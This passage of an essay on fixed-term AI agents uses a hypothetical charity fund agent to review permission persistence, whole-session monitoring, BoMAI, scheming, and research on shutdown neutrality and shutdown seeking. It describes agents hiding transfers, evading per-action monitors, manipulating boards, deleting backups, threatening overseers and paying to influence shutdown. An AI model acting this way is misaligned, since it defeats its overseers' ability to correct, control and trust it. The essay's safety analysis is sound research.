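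In the charity example, this check would stop delayed acts, such as a payment the agent scheduled on 30 December for 5 January, because the agent's authority would have expired by then. It would not stop the last-day conversion, because a payment made on 30 December would clear while the agent still had authority.

### Permissions that outlast the task

An agent may also leave permissions behind unintentionally. *When Consent Outlives Context* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares what eight coding agents store after a user responds to an approval request.

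| Agent | What it stores |
|---|---|
| OpenCode | The exact command |
| Codex | The opening part of the command |
| Gemini CLI | The name of the program |
| Goose | The name of the tool |
| Cline | A setting for a type of capability |
| Continue | A policy for the tool |
| OpenHands | An approval that lasts for the conversation |
| Aider | A rule for refusing |

How broad a stored approval is matters because the approval can remain in force in later tasks and sessions. If a Gemini CLI user permanently approves a change to one file's access settings, the stored rule covers the program that makes such changes and can match later commands for other files. The user may remember approving something much narrower. Zhang and colleagues point out that a permission can be as narrow as possible when granted and still become excessive once the reason for it has gone.

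These are tools for programmers, and their makers may change them at any time. But a fund platform that worked like Goose would turn the board's approval of one payment to a net supplier into a general permission to make payments. If next year's agent ran on the same platform, it could inherit that permission even though nobody had decided to grant it.

Research on agents has paid little attention to how to end permissions. In *Always-On Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) classified 435 works related to agents that keep information between tasks. They found that only 72 dealt with authority, meaning what permits a stored item to influence an action, and only 27 offered any way to roll back a change. They also found almost no work on letting an agent's access tokens expire when the authority behind them lapses, or on tracing an effect to the credential that produced it.

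Their collection is not exhaustive, and it covers research papers better than company practice. Expiring credentials are an established technique, so the charity can change its passwords on 1 January without waiting for new research. It would find it harder to work out what the agent had done with each password during the year.

*Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* (Kochar, Sugsavanvit and colleagues, 2026) proposes that users should be able to state what happens to an agent after it finishes a task. The strictest of the three preferences is to remove the agent entirely, along with its access, its connections to other services and its scheduled jobs. The second lets the agent stay but not start anything unless asked. The third lets it act unprompted but not move into new applications or obtain new access.

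Existing products offer only part of this. Kochar and colleagues audited 30 products from 18 companies and found that 11 of the 28 to which the question applied had a documented way to revoke an agent's access and clear its working state. Fourteen of 25 let users pause or delete scheduled tasks. Access limits were more common, with 21 of 28 letting users restrict which applications, sites, files and networks an agent could reach. The audit relied on companies' documentation and did not test whether the controls worked.

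The strictest preference would suit the charity well, with one large exception. It removes the agent and its access but would leave the promise to the clinic and the money at the foundation in place.

### What a hand-over would have to cover

Since the timer does not create a duty to hand over, the charity would have to write one. Before 31 December, the agent could have to list:

- every promise, contract and scheduled payment that continues into the new year, with the last date for cancelling it and the cost of doing so
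- every account, key and stored approval that it has used or created
- every note that a later agent might read
- everybody it has asked to act for the charity, with confirmation that they have stopped

An agent that wanted to hide a commitment would leave it off the list, so the charity should compare the list with records the agent can't change, such as the bank's own statements and a separate archive of sent mail. A discrepancy might be an innocent mistake, but the board would know where to look. An agent that expected this comparison would also have more reason to report everything.

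Reversing an act often means making up for it, because the charity can't undo a payment once the money belongs to somebody else. Ding and colleagues describe systems that pair each step of a task with a compensating step. For the charity, that might mean asking for a refund, cancelling later instalments or writing to tell a ministry that the board had not approved an earlier letter. If every entry in the list also refers to the decision behind it, a board that discovers a bad decision can find everything that followed from it.

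Restarting the old agent to sort out a problem could result in a grantee being paid twice. An agent restored from a saved state may phrase an earlier request slightly differently, and an outside service may treat it as new. It would be safer to give the agent a record of completed payments and no power to make new ones.

Ding and colleagues also point to a conflict between keeping a permanent record and honouring requests to delete information. The charity has a milder version of this problem, because it wants to remove notes that could steer next year's agent but may need them later as evidence. It could move them to an archive that only people can read.

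### What a reviewer can see

A written rule works only if the agent follows it or somebody notices when it doesn't, and noticing can be hard. OpenAI gave some of its staff access to a model designed to work independently for very long periods. The model behaved in unwanted ways that the company's tests had not revealed, and OpenAI paused access while it developed new tests and safeguards.

Many existing controls check one action at a time, blocking some and asking a person to approve others. OpenAI found that every step could look acceptable while the whole sequence led to a result nobody would have approved. Its new monitor therefore reviews everything the model has done so far in a session. It can pause the work and alert the user, who can let the model continue if it was a false alarm.

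The fund agent's year could follow the same pattern. In August it adds the malaria foundation to the list of payees, in October it postpones several clinic grants over missing paperwork, and in December it pays the foundation from a larger balance than usual. Each step has an ordinary explanation. A reviewer who saw only the December payment would probably approve it, but one who saw the whole year might ask why the clinics were still waiting.

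Even a monitor that reads the whole sequence needs a clear scope. OpenAI's monitor looks for signs that a model is bypassing a user's constraint or a safety boundary. If the charity never said whether the agent could commit next year's budget, a promise to a clinic doesn't bypass either one. The monitor would also have to be told that the board was considering school meals, since otherwise a payment to a malaria foundation would look like what the charity wanted.

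Monitoring also depends on what the reviewer can read. In one of OpenAI's cases, the model's purpose was easy to establish because it had openly described in its reasoning what it was doing and why. But OpenAI may not show a model's hidden reasoning to the businesses that use its models, or may show them only a summary. The charity might have to rely on payments, messages and files, and leave the reasoning for the developer to read.

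Conversions are probably rare, so even an accurate monitor would mostly raise false alarms. Suppose the agent makes 400 payments in a year and four are conversions. A monitor that flags 90% of conversions and 5% of ordinary payments would flag about 23 payments, and only three or four of them would be conversions. A charity could examine 23 payments carefully, but a company whose agents take thousands of actions a day would be under pressure to make the monitor less sensitive. OpenAI has been adjusting its deliberately cautious first version to interrupt less often.

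To test the monitor, OpenAI recreated a small number of situations in which the model had misbehaved. With the new safeguards, the monitor caught considerably more of the misconduct than before, and reviewers judged everything it missed to be low-severity. OpenAI gives no rates, and a model put in the same situation again doesn't always repeat the misconduct, because models behave somewhat randomly.

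The term "low severity" also covers some surprising cases, including one in which the model issued a command that would have shut down every process it had permission to stop. The command failed only because it timed out. The label is reasonable if severity means damage done, but a charity deciding whether to trust the same agent with next year's fund would learn almost as much from an attempted transfer that the bank happened to reject as from a successful one.

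OpenAI also found that its models got worse at remembering their instructions over long runs, and that training them to remember kept them behaving as intended for longer. A fund agent that broke a January instruction in November might therefore have forgotten it and had no plan to influence the following year. The charity could easily test this by repeating the scope to the agent every month. If the breaches stopped, forgetting would be the more likely explanation, although the agent might also have stopped because it took the reminders as a sign that somebody was checking.

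A monitor that follows one session at a time can also miss what several agents do together, because each may contribute only a small part of the result, as the agents in the July attack on Hugging Face did. A charity with separate agents for grants, contracts and publicity would need somebody to look at all three together.

### Reviewing the agent's work after it has stopped

A session can be paused only while it is running, but much of the evidence about a conversion appears later, when the foundation publishes its accounts, the clinic asks for its second instalment or next year's agent starts to follow the old agent's notes. A reviewer who looked at the contest entry on the day OpenAI closed it would have recorded a small breach and a quick correction, but the later entries showed how far the method had spread.

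Later review also keeps some of the deterrent that would otherwise disappear on the last day, provided that the charity can still reverse what it finds, as Congress can under the look-back provision for late rules. How long review should last depends on the act. For the three-year grant, the board can check at each instalment whether it ever approved the promise. A bank transfer may need attention within days. For persuasion, no period is clearly long enough, and the best the board can do may be to tell the ministry which messages it did not authorise.

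This kind of review depends on records that the charity might delete under other rules. To protect users' privacy, Kochar and colleagues propose keeping a record of an agent's actions only as long as the task needs it by default, unless the user chooses otherwise or the law requires it. That default makes sense for somebody booking a holiday, but a charity that followed it on 31 December would erase the evidence it needed in March. The charity should therefore decide to keep the records when it first gives the agent the account.

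## Training agents whose goals end with the term or that are indifferent to run length

Reviewing an agent's work after its end date can catch some conversions, but the agent still has the same reason to attempt them. Researchers have proposed several designs that might remove that reason, mostly to stop agents from seizing power or resisting shutdown. An agent that does neither can still move the charity's money in December, so each design needs a separate test on the fund.

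### A goal that ends with the episode

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) describes BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence), a program that runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It prints text on a screen, and the operator types replies and gives it rewards between 0 and 1. It works in time-limited episodes. If the operator presses the button that opens the door, the episode ends before the door opens, and any remaining steps earn nothing.

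BoMAI chooses its actions only to maximise its reward in the current episode. It can affect the outside world only through the operator, who can't leave the room until the episode is over. By then, BoMAI has received all the reward it was trying to maximise. A plan to gain influence outside the room might succeed, but it wouldn't increase that reward.

The charity could copy BoMAI's short-lived goal by asking for the fewest malaria cases by 31 December, but it could not copy the sealed room, because a fund agent has to make payments and write letters. The agent would therefore still have a reason to seek influence that helps it during the year, and some of that influence might last longer. For example, it might accept a three-year contract with a large cancellation fee because the supplier promised to deliver nets in August. The agent would not be trying to bind next year's board, but it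 would have no reason to avoid doing so.

Cohen and colleagues point out that even in the sealed version, BoMAI might come to believe that its reward is whatever number the computer has stored. It could then try to trick the operator into starting an outside process that would later change that number. To prevent this, they bias BoMAI against models of the world that need a lot of memory to predict what happens within an episode. Their proof assumes that keeping track of the outside world takes extra memory, so a strong enough bias should eventually leave BoMAI with a model in which its outside influence can't affect the current reward. The proof covers only BoMAI's behaviour in the long run. BoMAI is also impossible to build as described, because it would have to simulate the entire world.

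The charity could create a similar gap by accident. Suppose it judges the agent by the number of cases up to 31 December, but the health ministry publishes that number in March. An agent that cares about the published number has a goal that extends to March. In December, it could gain by persuading officials to use a narrower definition of a case.

An agent that doesn't care about the future may also make threats more freely. Cohen and colleagues consider whether BoMAI might threaten to cause damage outside the room unless it gets a high reward, since it would have no incentive to call off the threat afterwards. They think the operator could defeat most threats by leaving the room and doing nothing. The charity would find it harder to defeat a threat, because its agent can empty the account without anyone's help.

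### Why short training might still produce long goals

Developers have to train a goal into a language model because they can't write it in directly, and a model trained on short tasks may end up with a longer-term goal. Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs* distinguishes the period that the model cares about from the "incentivized episode", which is the time after an action during which training directly penalises the model for ignoring the consequences. If training runs from 1 January to 1 July, the incentivized episode can't exceed six months, because nothing that happens later can affect the training.

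A model trained over a fixed period can still develop a goal that extends beyond it. Suppose developers reward a model for the gold coins it collects in ten minutes. A model that wants as many coins as possible in ten minutes and one that wants as many as possible over all time might behave identically and so earn the same reward. Carlsmith compares this to evolution, which has run for only a few billion years but has produced some people who care about what happens in a trillion years.

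Carlsmith gives several reasons why training might produce the longer goal. Training may favour simple goals, and a goal without a deadline could be simpler. A simpler goal might also free some of the model's capacity for collecting coins, so that it earned slightly more reward. Even if the longer goal earned slightly less, training might not remove it. Carlsmith also suspects that models trained on month-long or year-long tasks are more likely to develop goals that extend even further into the future, because they get used to reasoning about distant consequences. He describes part of this argument as a hazy intuition.

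The main argument for expecting short-term goals is that training never directly pushes a model to care about anything beyond the episode, and it penalises a model that gives up reward during the episode for something later. According to Carlsmith, this applies equally to episodes of five minutes and of a year. The exception is a model with a longer-term goal that behaves well in training so that it can pursue that goal afterwards.

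This penalty may not discourage the conversion that the charity is worried about. Suppose a developer trains the fund agent on simulated years and scores it on malaria cases up to 31 December. The training would penalise an agent that neglected its lending in the autumn to prepare a transfer. But a quick transfer on the last day comes too late to affect the score, so an agent that made one would score as well as one that returned the money. To penalise that transfer, the developer would have to deduct points for money missing at the hand-over, and the simulated charity would have to notice that it was missing.

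Developers can also be wrong about how far into the future the training pressure extends. Carlsmith describes a game in which an agent can either take 1 point for itself each day or give 10 points to the next day's agent. If each day is a separate episode, training should teach the agent to take the point. Some standard methods do, but Krueger and colleagues (2020) found that one method, Q-learning, sometimes produced agents that helped the next day's agent almost 90% of the time. Q-learning keeps a running estimate of the reward that follows each action. Agents that usually gave the points away had also usually received 10 points from the previous day's agent, which made giving look like the better choice.

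A fund agent trained in a similar way could learn to leave money or contacts for next year's agent, even if its developers treated every year as a separate episode. They would need to test for this directly, for example by letting the agent give up some of its own score to help its successor and seeing whether it does.

### The demand for agents that plan ahead

Many customers will want agents with longer-term goals. Carlsmith's example is a company that wants to maximise its profit over the next year. Developers can't train a model for this by letting it act, waiting a year to see the profit, and repeating the process thousands of times. They could instead have people judge after a short time whether the model's actions seem likely to raise profit later. If this works as intended, the model will pursue results that come long after its training episode ends.

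The model might instead learn to impress the judges. Carlsmith also warns that people can't easily tell similar long-term goals apart from early behaviour. Judges might correctly predict that a model's plan will make the company successful in three years without noticing that it will also harm other people. In the charity's case, a judge might approve a plan because it should reduce malaria next year, without noticing that it works by committing money the board wanted to keep.

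Carlsmith also expects some developers to build agents from models they never trained on the final goal. The user would supply the goal in an instruction, as the charity does. The words "as much as possible" in the charity's message might then affect how far into the future the goal extends more than the model's training does.

### Agents with no preference about when they stop

Elliott Thornley has proposed a way to keep agents from resisting shutdown without controlling everything else they want. His condition is called Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories, or POST. A trajectory is one complete way that things could go for the agent, and its length is the time until shutdown. An agent satisfies POST if:

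- it has no preference between any two trajectories of different lengths
- it has preferences between many pairs of trajectories of the same length

"Preference" here describes behaviour. An agent prefers one option if it would always choose it. It has no preference if it would choose at random, and would still do so if one option were slightly improved. Suppose an agent that satisfies POST chooses randomly between a six-month run that prevents 100 malaria cases and a twelve-month run that prevents 200. It will still choose randomly if the longer run prevents 300.

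Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, explain how this is meant to help when the agent isn't sure what its actions will lead to. Thornley proved that POST, along with some other conditions, leads an agent to compare two options X and Y by adding up their value at each possible length l. The agent chooses X if

Σ u(X | l) > Σ u(Y | l)

where u(X | l) is the value of X to the agent if shutdown comes at time l. The probability of each shutdown time does not appear. The agent acts as if it could not change when shutdown comes, so it has no reason to spend anything on delaying it.

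To train such agents, researchers make them play the same small game many times without any memory of earlier rounds. In a typical game, the agent moves around a grid and collects coins. It can reach a coin worth 2 before shutdown, or press a button that delays shutdown and then reach a coin worth 4. In round i, a coin worth c earns a reward of

λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) × c/m

Here m is the most the agent could have collected in a run of the length it chose, k is the number of available lengths, and a is how often it has already chosen that length. The constant λ lies between 0 and 1.

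Dividing by m means the coin worth 2 in a short run and the coin worth 4 in a long one both count as 1. The other factor rewards varying the run length. With λ = 0.9 and two lengths, if an agent chose the long run in round 1, its reward in round 2 is multiplied by 0.95 for another long run or by 1.05 for a short one. The agent can't alternate because it can't remember what it chose, so its best policy is to choose the length at random and then collect as much as it can.

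### Results in grids and language models

Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024) first showed in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* that simple agents could learn this behaviour. Cullen and colleagues then tested neural networks on 200 grids whose designs had not appeared in training. They measured neutrality, which is 1 if the agent chooses evenly between two lengths and 0 if it always chooses the same one. They also measured usefulness, the share of available coins the agent collected given the length it chose.

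Agents with ordinary rewards scored 0 for neutrality and 0.64 to 0.67 for usefulness, depending on the training algorithm. Agents with the new rewards scored about 0.75 to 0.77 for neutrality and 0.74 for usefulness. Cullen and colleagues suggest that the unexpected gain in usefulness arose because choosing at random kept the agents from relying too much on the details of the training grids.

A revised version of the study, also called *Towards shutdownable agents*, reports results for two language models with about 8 billion parameters each. The researchers trained them on 2,048 written choices between short and long runs, then tested them on new kinds of task. They also let the models give up points to make a later shutdown more likely, an option that did not appear in training. For example, a model might have equal chances of a short run worth 10 points and a long one worth 20, for an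 average of 15. By giving up 1 point, it could raise the chance of the long run to 90% and the average to 18. A model that maximised its average score would give up the point, but one that treated the shutdown time as fixed would not.

| | Qwen3-8B, before and after | Llama-3.1-8B, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Average probability of choosing a long run | 99.5%, 48.7% | 78.9%, 50.2% |
| Average probability of paying to influence shutdown | 62.0%, 29.7% | 41.8%, 22.7% |
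| Share of test prompts where paying was the likeliest choice | 59.4%, 0.6% | 53.0%, 0% |

The training did more than make the models choose at random, which would have brought the probability of paying close to 50%. But a model that still pays to influence its shutdown in more than a fifth of cases is not reliably neutral. Llama also generalized too far from the training, and became less likely to influence shutdown even when that would have improved its score at every run length. Both models are much less capable than the leading models of 2026, and all of these tests were multiple-choice questions.

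### What a neutral agent would do with the fund

The charity's agent will stop on 31 December whether it returns the money or converts it. Both choices therefore lead to runs of the same length, and POST allows the agent to prefer either. What it prefers depends on whether events after shutdown count. In the fund model, with a return value of 1 and nothing else counting against conversion, the last-day values of a unit are:

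| What the agent's preferences cover | Return | Convert |
|---|---|---|
| Only events before shutdown | 0 | 0 |
| Later events as well | 1 | 2.5 |

In the grid games, an agent can't collect coins after shutdown, so its preferences cover only what happens before then. But POST groups trajectories by when the agent stops, and doesn't prevent the agent from caring about what happens afterward. An agent that wants to reduce malaria as much as possible can satisfy POST and still prefer the twelve-month run that leaves the foundation with the money.

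Neutrality could even make the agent convert earlier. Suppose there is a small chance that the charity will switch it off without notice at the end of June and recover the money. If the agent converts on 1 January, the unit is worth 2.5 whether shutdown comes in June or December. If it waits, the unit is worth 1.23 with a June shutdown and 2.61 with a December one. An agent that maximises expected value would wait unless the chance of a June shutdown was above about 8%. An agent that gave the two dates equal weight would add the values for each option, getting 5.0 for converting in January and 3.84 for waiting, so it would convert in January however unlikely a June shutdown was. Cullen and colleagues note that a neutral agent's weights need not be equal, so this result isn't inevitable.

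The charity also could no longer deter the agent from misusing money in March by threatening to switch it off in April. That threat works by making early shutdown more likely, which a neutral agent ignores. The charity could still deter the agent by threatening to take away the rest of the fund while leaving the agent running, because that would reduce what it could achieve in a run of any given length.

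In the online discussion of *Towards shutdownable agents*, a commenter raised the related problem of agents that create other agents. Someone who was apparently one of the researchers replied that POST alone doesn't guarantee against this, because an agent that satisfied POST would create another agent if doing so looked worthwhile at every possible run length. They also gave two reasons for reassurance. First, exact copies would be neutral too, and making a capable copy without the neutrality would be difficult. Second, a neutral agent wouldn't sacrifice anything to hide its actions from people who might shut it down, so they would probably notice.

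The second reassurance is weaker for conversion. The agent has no reason to hide a transfer to avoid being switched off, but it has a good reason to hide one to stop the charity from reversing it, because a reversal in January would change what its twelve-month run achieved. The agent could therefore be open about anything that might get it shut down but still hide where the money went.

Training the same kind of indifference to conversion wouldn't help. An agent with no preference between returning the money and moving it would choose at random, and the charity would lose the money about half the time. Random choice is acceptable for run length only because the charity can decide when to switch the agent off.

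### Thorstad's objections

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, published in June 2026, Thorstad argues that neutrality makes agents perform worse than they should. He compares a neutral agent to someone who refuses to pay taxes because he will be better off with the money whether or not he goes to jail. This person ignores that not paying makes jail more likely. Similarly, a neutral agent does its best with each possible run length but doesn't consider that a longer run might let it do more good.

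The usefulness score does not reflect this loss. In the game with coins worth 2 and 4, an ordinary agent collects 4, while a neutral one averages 3. If the second coin were worth 100, the ordinary agent would collect 100 and the neutral one would average 51, and the gap would keep growing without limit as the coin's value rose. Both agents would still have perfect usefulness scores, because each would collect all it could in the run length it chose.

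Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure differs from usefulness in the ordinary sense, which they plan to test. They cite Thornley's argument that neutral agents can be useful in that sense too, because they behave like agents that try to do as much as possible but are certain that they can't affect their own shutdown. Similarly, a person who believed that nothing could change the date of his death might still plan carefully for each year he could have.

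A fixed term removes most of the drawback of making an agent indifferent to run length, because the agent doesn't choose how long it runs. The problem would return if the charity asked the agent in December whether it needed another month to finish delivering nets, since an indifferent agent might answer at random. The charity could avoid this by using the delivery records to decide for itself.

Thorstad's other objection is that agents may not need this training to accept shutdown. Thornley's theorems on the shutdown problem assume that an agent doesn't care, for its own sake, whether it has interfered with the shutdown button. Thorstad replies that a request can change what an agent prefers. His dog prefers to eat something disgusting it finds on a walk, but prefers to drop it once he asks. A request could also change an AI agent's preferences, both because it is evidence that carrying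 on would do harm and because an agent that respects people's wishes will object to defying it.

Only one of these helps much with a fixed term. The charity chose 31 December before the agent started and will end the term then however well the work has gone, so the agent can't infer from the date whether its plans are harmful. The agent could still return the money out of respect for the board's wishes, but that would take the kind of aversion that Anthropic's training on ethical advice tried to produce, which POST neither provides nor requires. The charity could make its request more informative by explaining why it wants the money back. If school meals would save more lives than nets, an agent that cares about people as well as malaria might change its mind.

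### Agents that want to be switched off

In *Shutdown-Seeking AI*, Simon Goldstein and Pamela Robinson (2025) propose giving an agent the goal of being shut down and making useful work the way to achieve it. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* describes an earlier version of the idea from Martin and colleagues (2016), in which the agent receives negative rewards for as long as it runs and zero once it has stopped for good. Such an agent is fairly safe, but it shuts itself down at the first opportunity, so it is not very useful unless it has to work first.

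A fixed term makes the arrangement harder to run. If the charity will switch the agent off on 31 December anyway, the agent has no reason to do anything unless good work brings the date forward. If the charity promised to stop the agent as soon as it had spent the budget well, the agent would prefer grants that are quick to approve. The charity would do better to offer an early shutdown in return for a clean hand-over. Returning the money would then directly serve the agent's goal, and the agent would have no interest in next year's malaria budget.

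The agent would also look for faster ways to get switched off, and misconduct might be the fastest. Suppose it loses 1 point for each month it runs. It would lose 12 points by working until December, but openly sending the balance to a stranger in March might get it switched off that week, after losing only about 3. Switching the agent off, the charity's normal response to a suspicious payment, would reward it. To discourage misconduct, the charity would have to keep a misbehaving agent running, presumably without access to the money, and the agent might not believe that it would.

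The agent could also manipulate people less openly, for instance by persuading the board that AI agents are too dangerous to use, a belief that could easily outlast the agent's term. In Martin and colleagues' model, the agent can never leave the shutdown state, but a real charity could restart its agent from a saved copy. If the agent's goal is to stay off, being restarted next year would count against it. Its goal would therefore be open-ended, and it would have a reason to delete backups or turn the board against using it again. Giving the agent credit only for the moment of shutdown would avoid this.

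Cullen and colleagues also mention a proposal by Dalrymple (2022) to use "time-bounded" goals, which would make an agent prefer to shut down after a certain period. That would fit a fund agent better, since it could want to work until December and then stop. But if the goal also gave no value to later events, the agent would make bad grants, which is the usual weakness of a term-bound agent.

### Which grants each agent would choose

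Suppose that in November the agent can spend £50,000 on one of two projects:

| Project | Cases prevented by 31 December | Cases prevented later |
|---|---|---|
| Spraying houses with insecticide | 300 | 100 |
| Distributing bed nets | 100 | 900 |

An agent with a term-bound goal chooses the spraying, and the charity prevents 400 cases instead of 1,000. The agent's choices get worse as the year goes on. By the last week of December, hardly any grant can prevent a case before the deadline, so the agent has little reason to prefer a good grant to a useless one. Projects that take years to pay off, such as training nurses, would rarely get money at any time of year.

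A neutral agent whose preferences cover events after shutdown would choose the nets and would have the usual reason to convert the remaining money on the last day. If its preferences stopped at shutdown, it would choose the spraying. A shutdown-seeking agent would choose whichever project got it switched off sooner, so the quality of its grants would depend entirely on the conditions the charity had set for shutdown.

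A charity might get good grants from an agent with a short-term goal by changing how it scores them. Reviewers could estimate by 31 December how many cases each grant will eventually prevent, and make the score final that day. The nets would then score 1,000 and the spraying 400. An agent that cared only about this score would choose the nets even if it didn't care what happened in January. The reviewers would also have to give unauthorised payments a negative score, since a transfer to the malaria foundation might otherwise look like an excellent grant.

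This arrangement depends on the reviewers' judgment. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that BoMAI would try to give convincing answers, which would be correct only to the extent that the operator could recognise correct ones. They suggest asking in a later episode for the best argument that a proposal will fail, so that the operator gradually becomes a better judge. The charity could ask for the same kind of argument before approving any large grant. But if it trained the agent on the reviewers' scores, the agent might come to care about the later cases themselves, a risk that Carlsmith describes using the example of company profits.

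The charity could also let the agent recommend grants while its staff make the payments, which is closer to the sealed room. The agent would never hold the money, and it would have finished its work before anyone acted on its advice. But the staff would have to read and approve every payment, so the charity would lose much of the time it had hoped to save.
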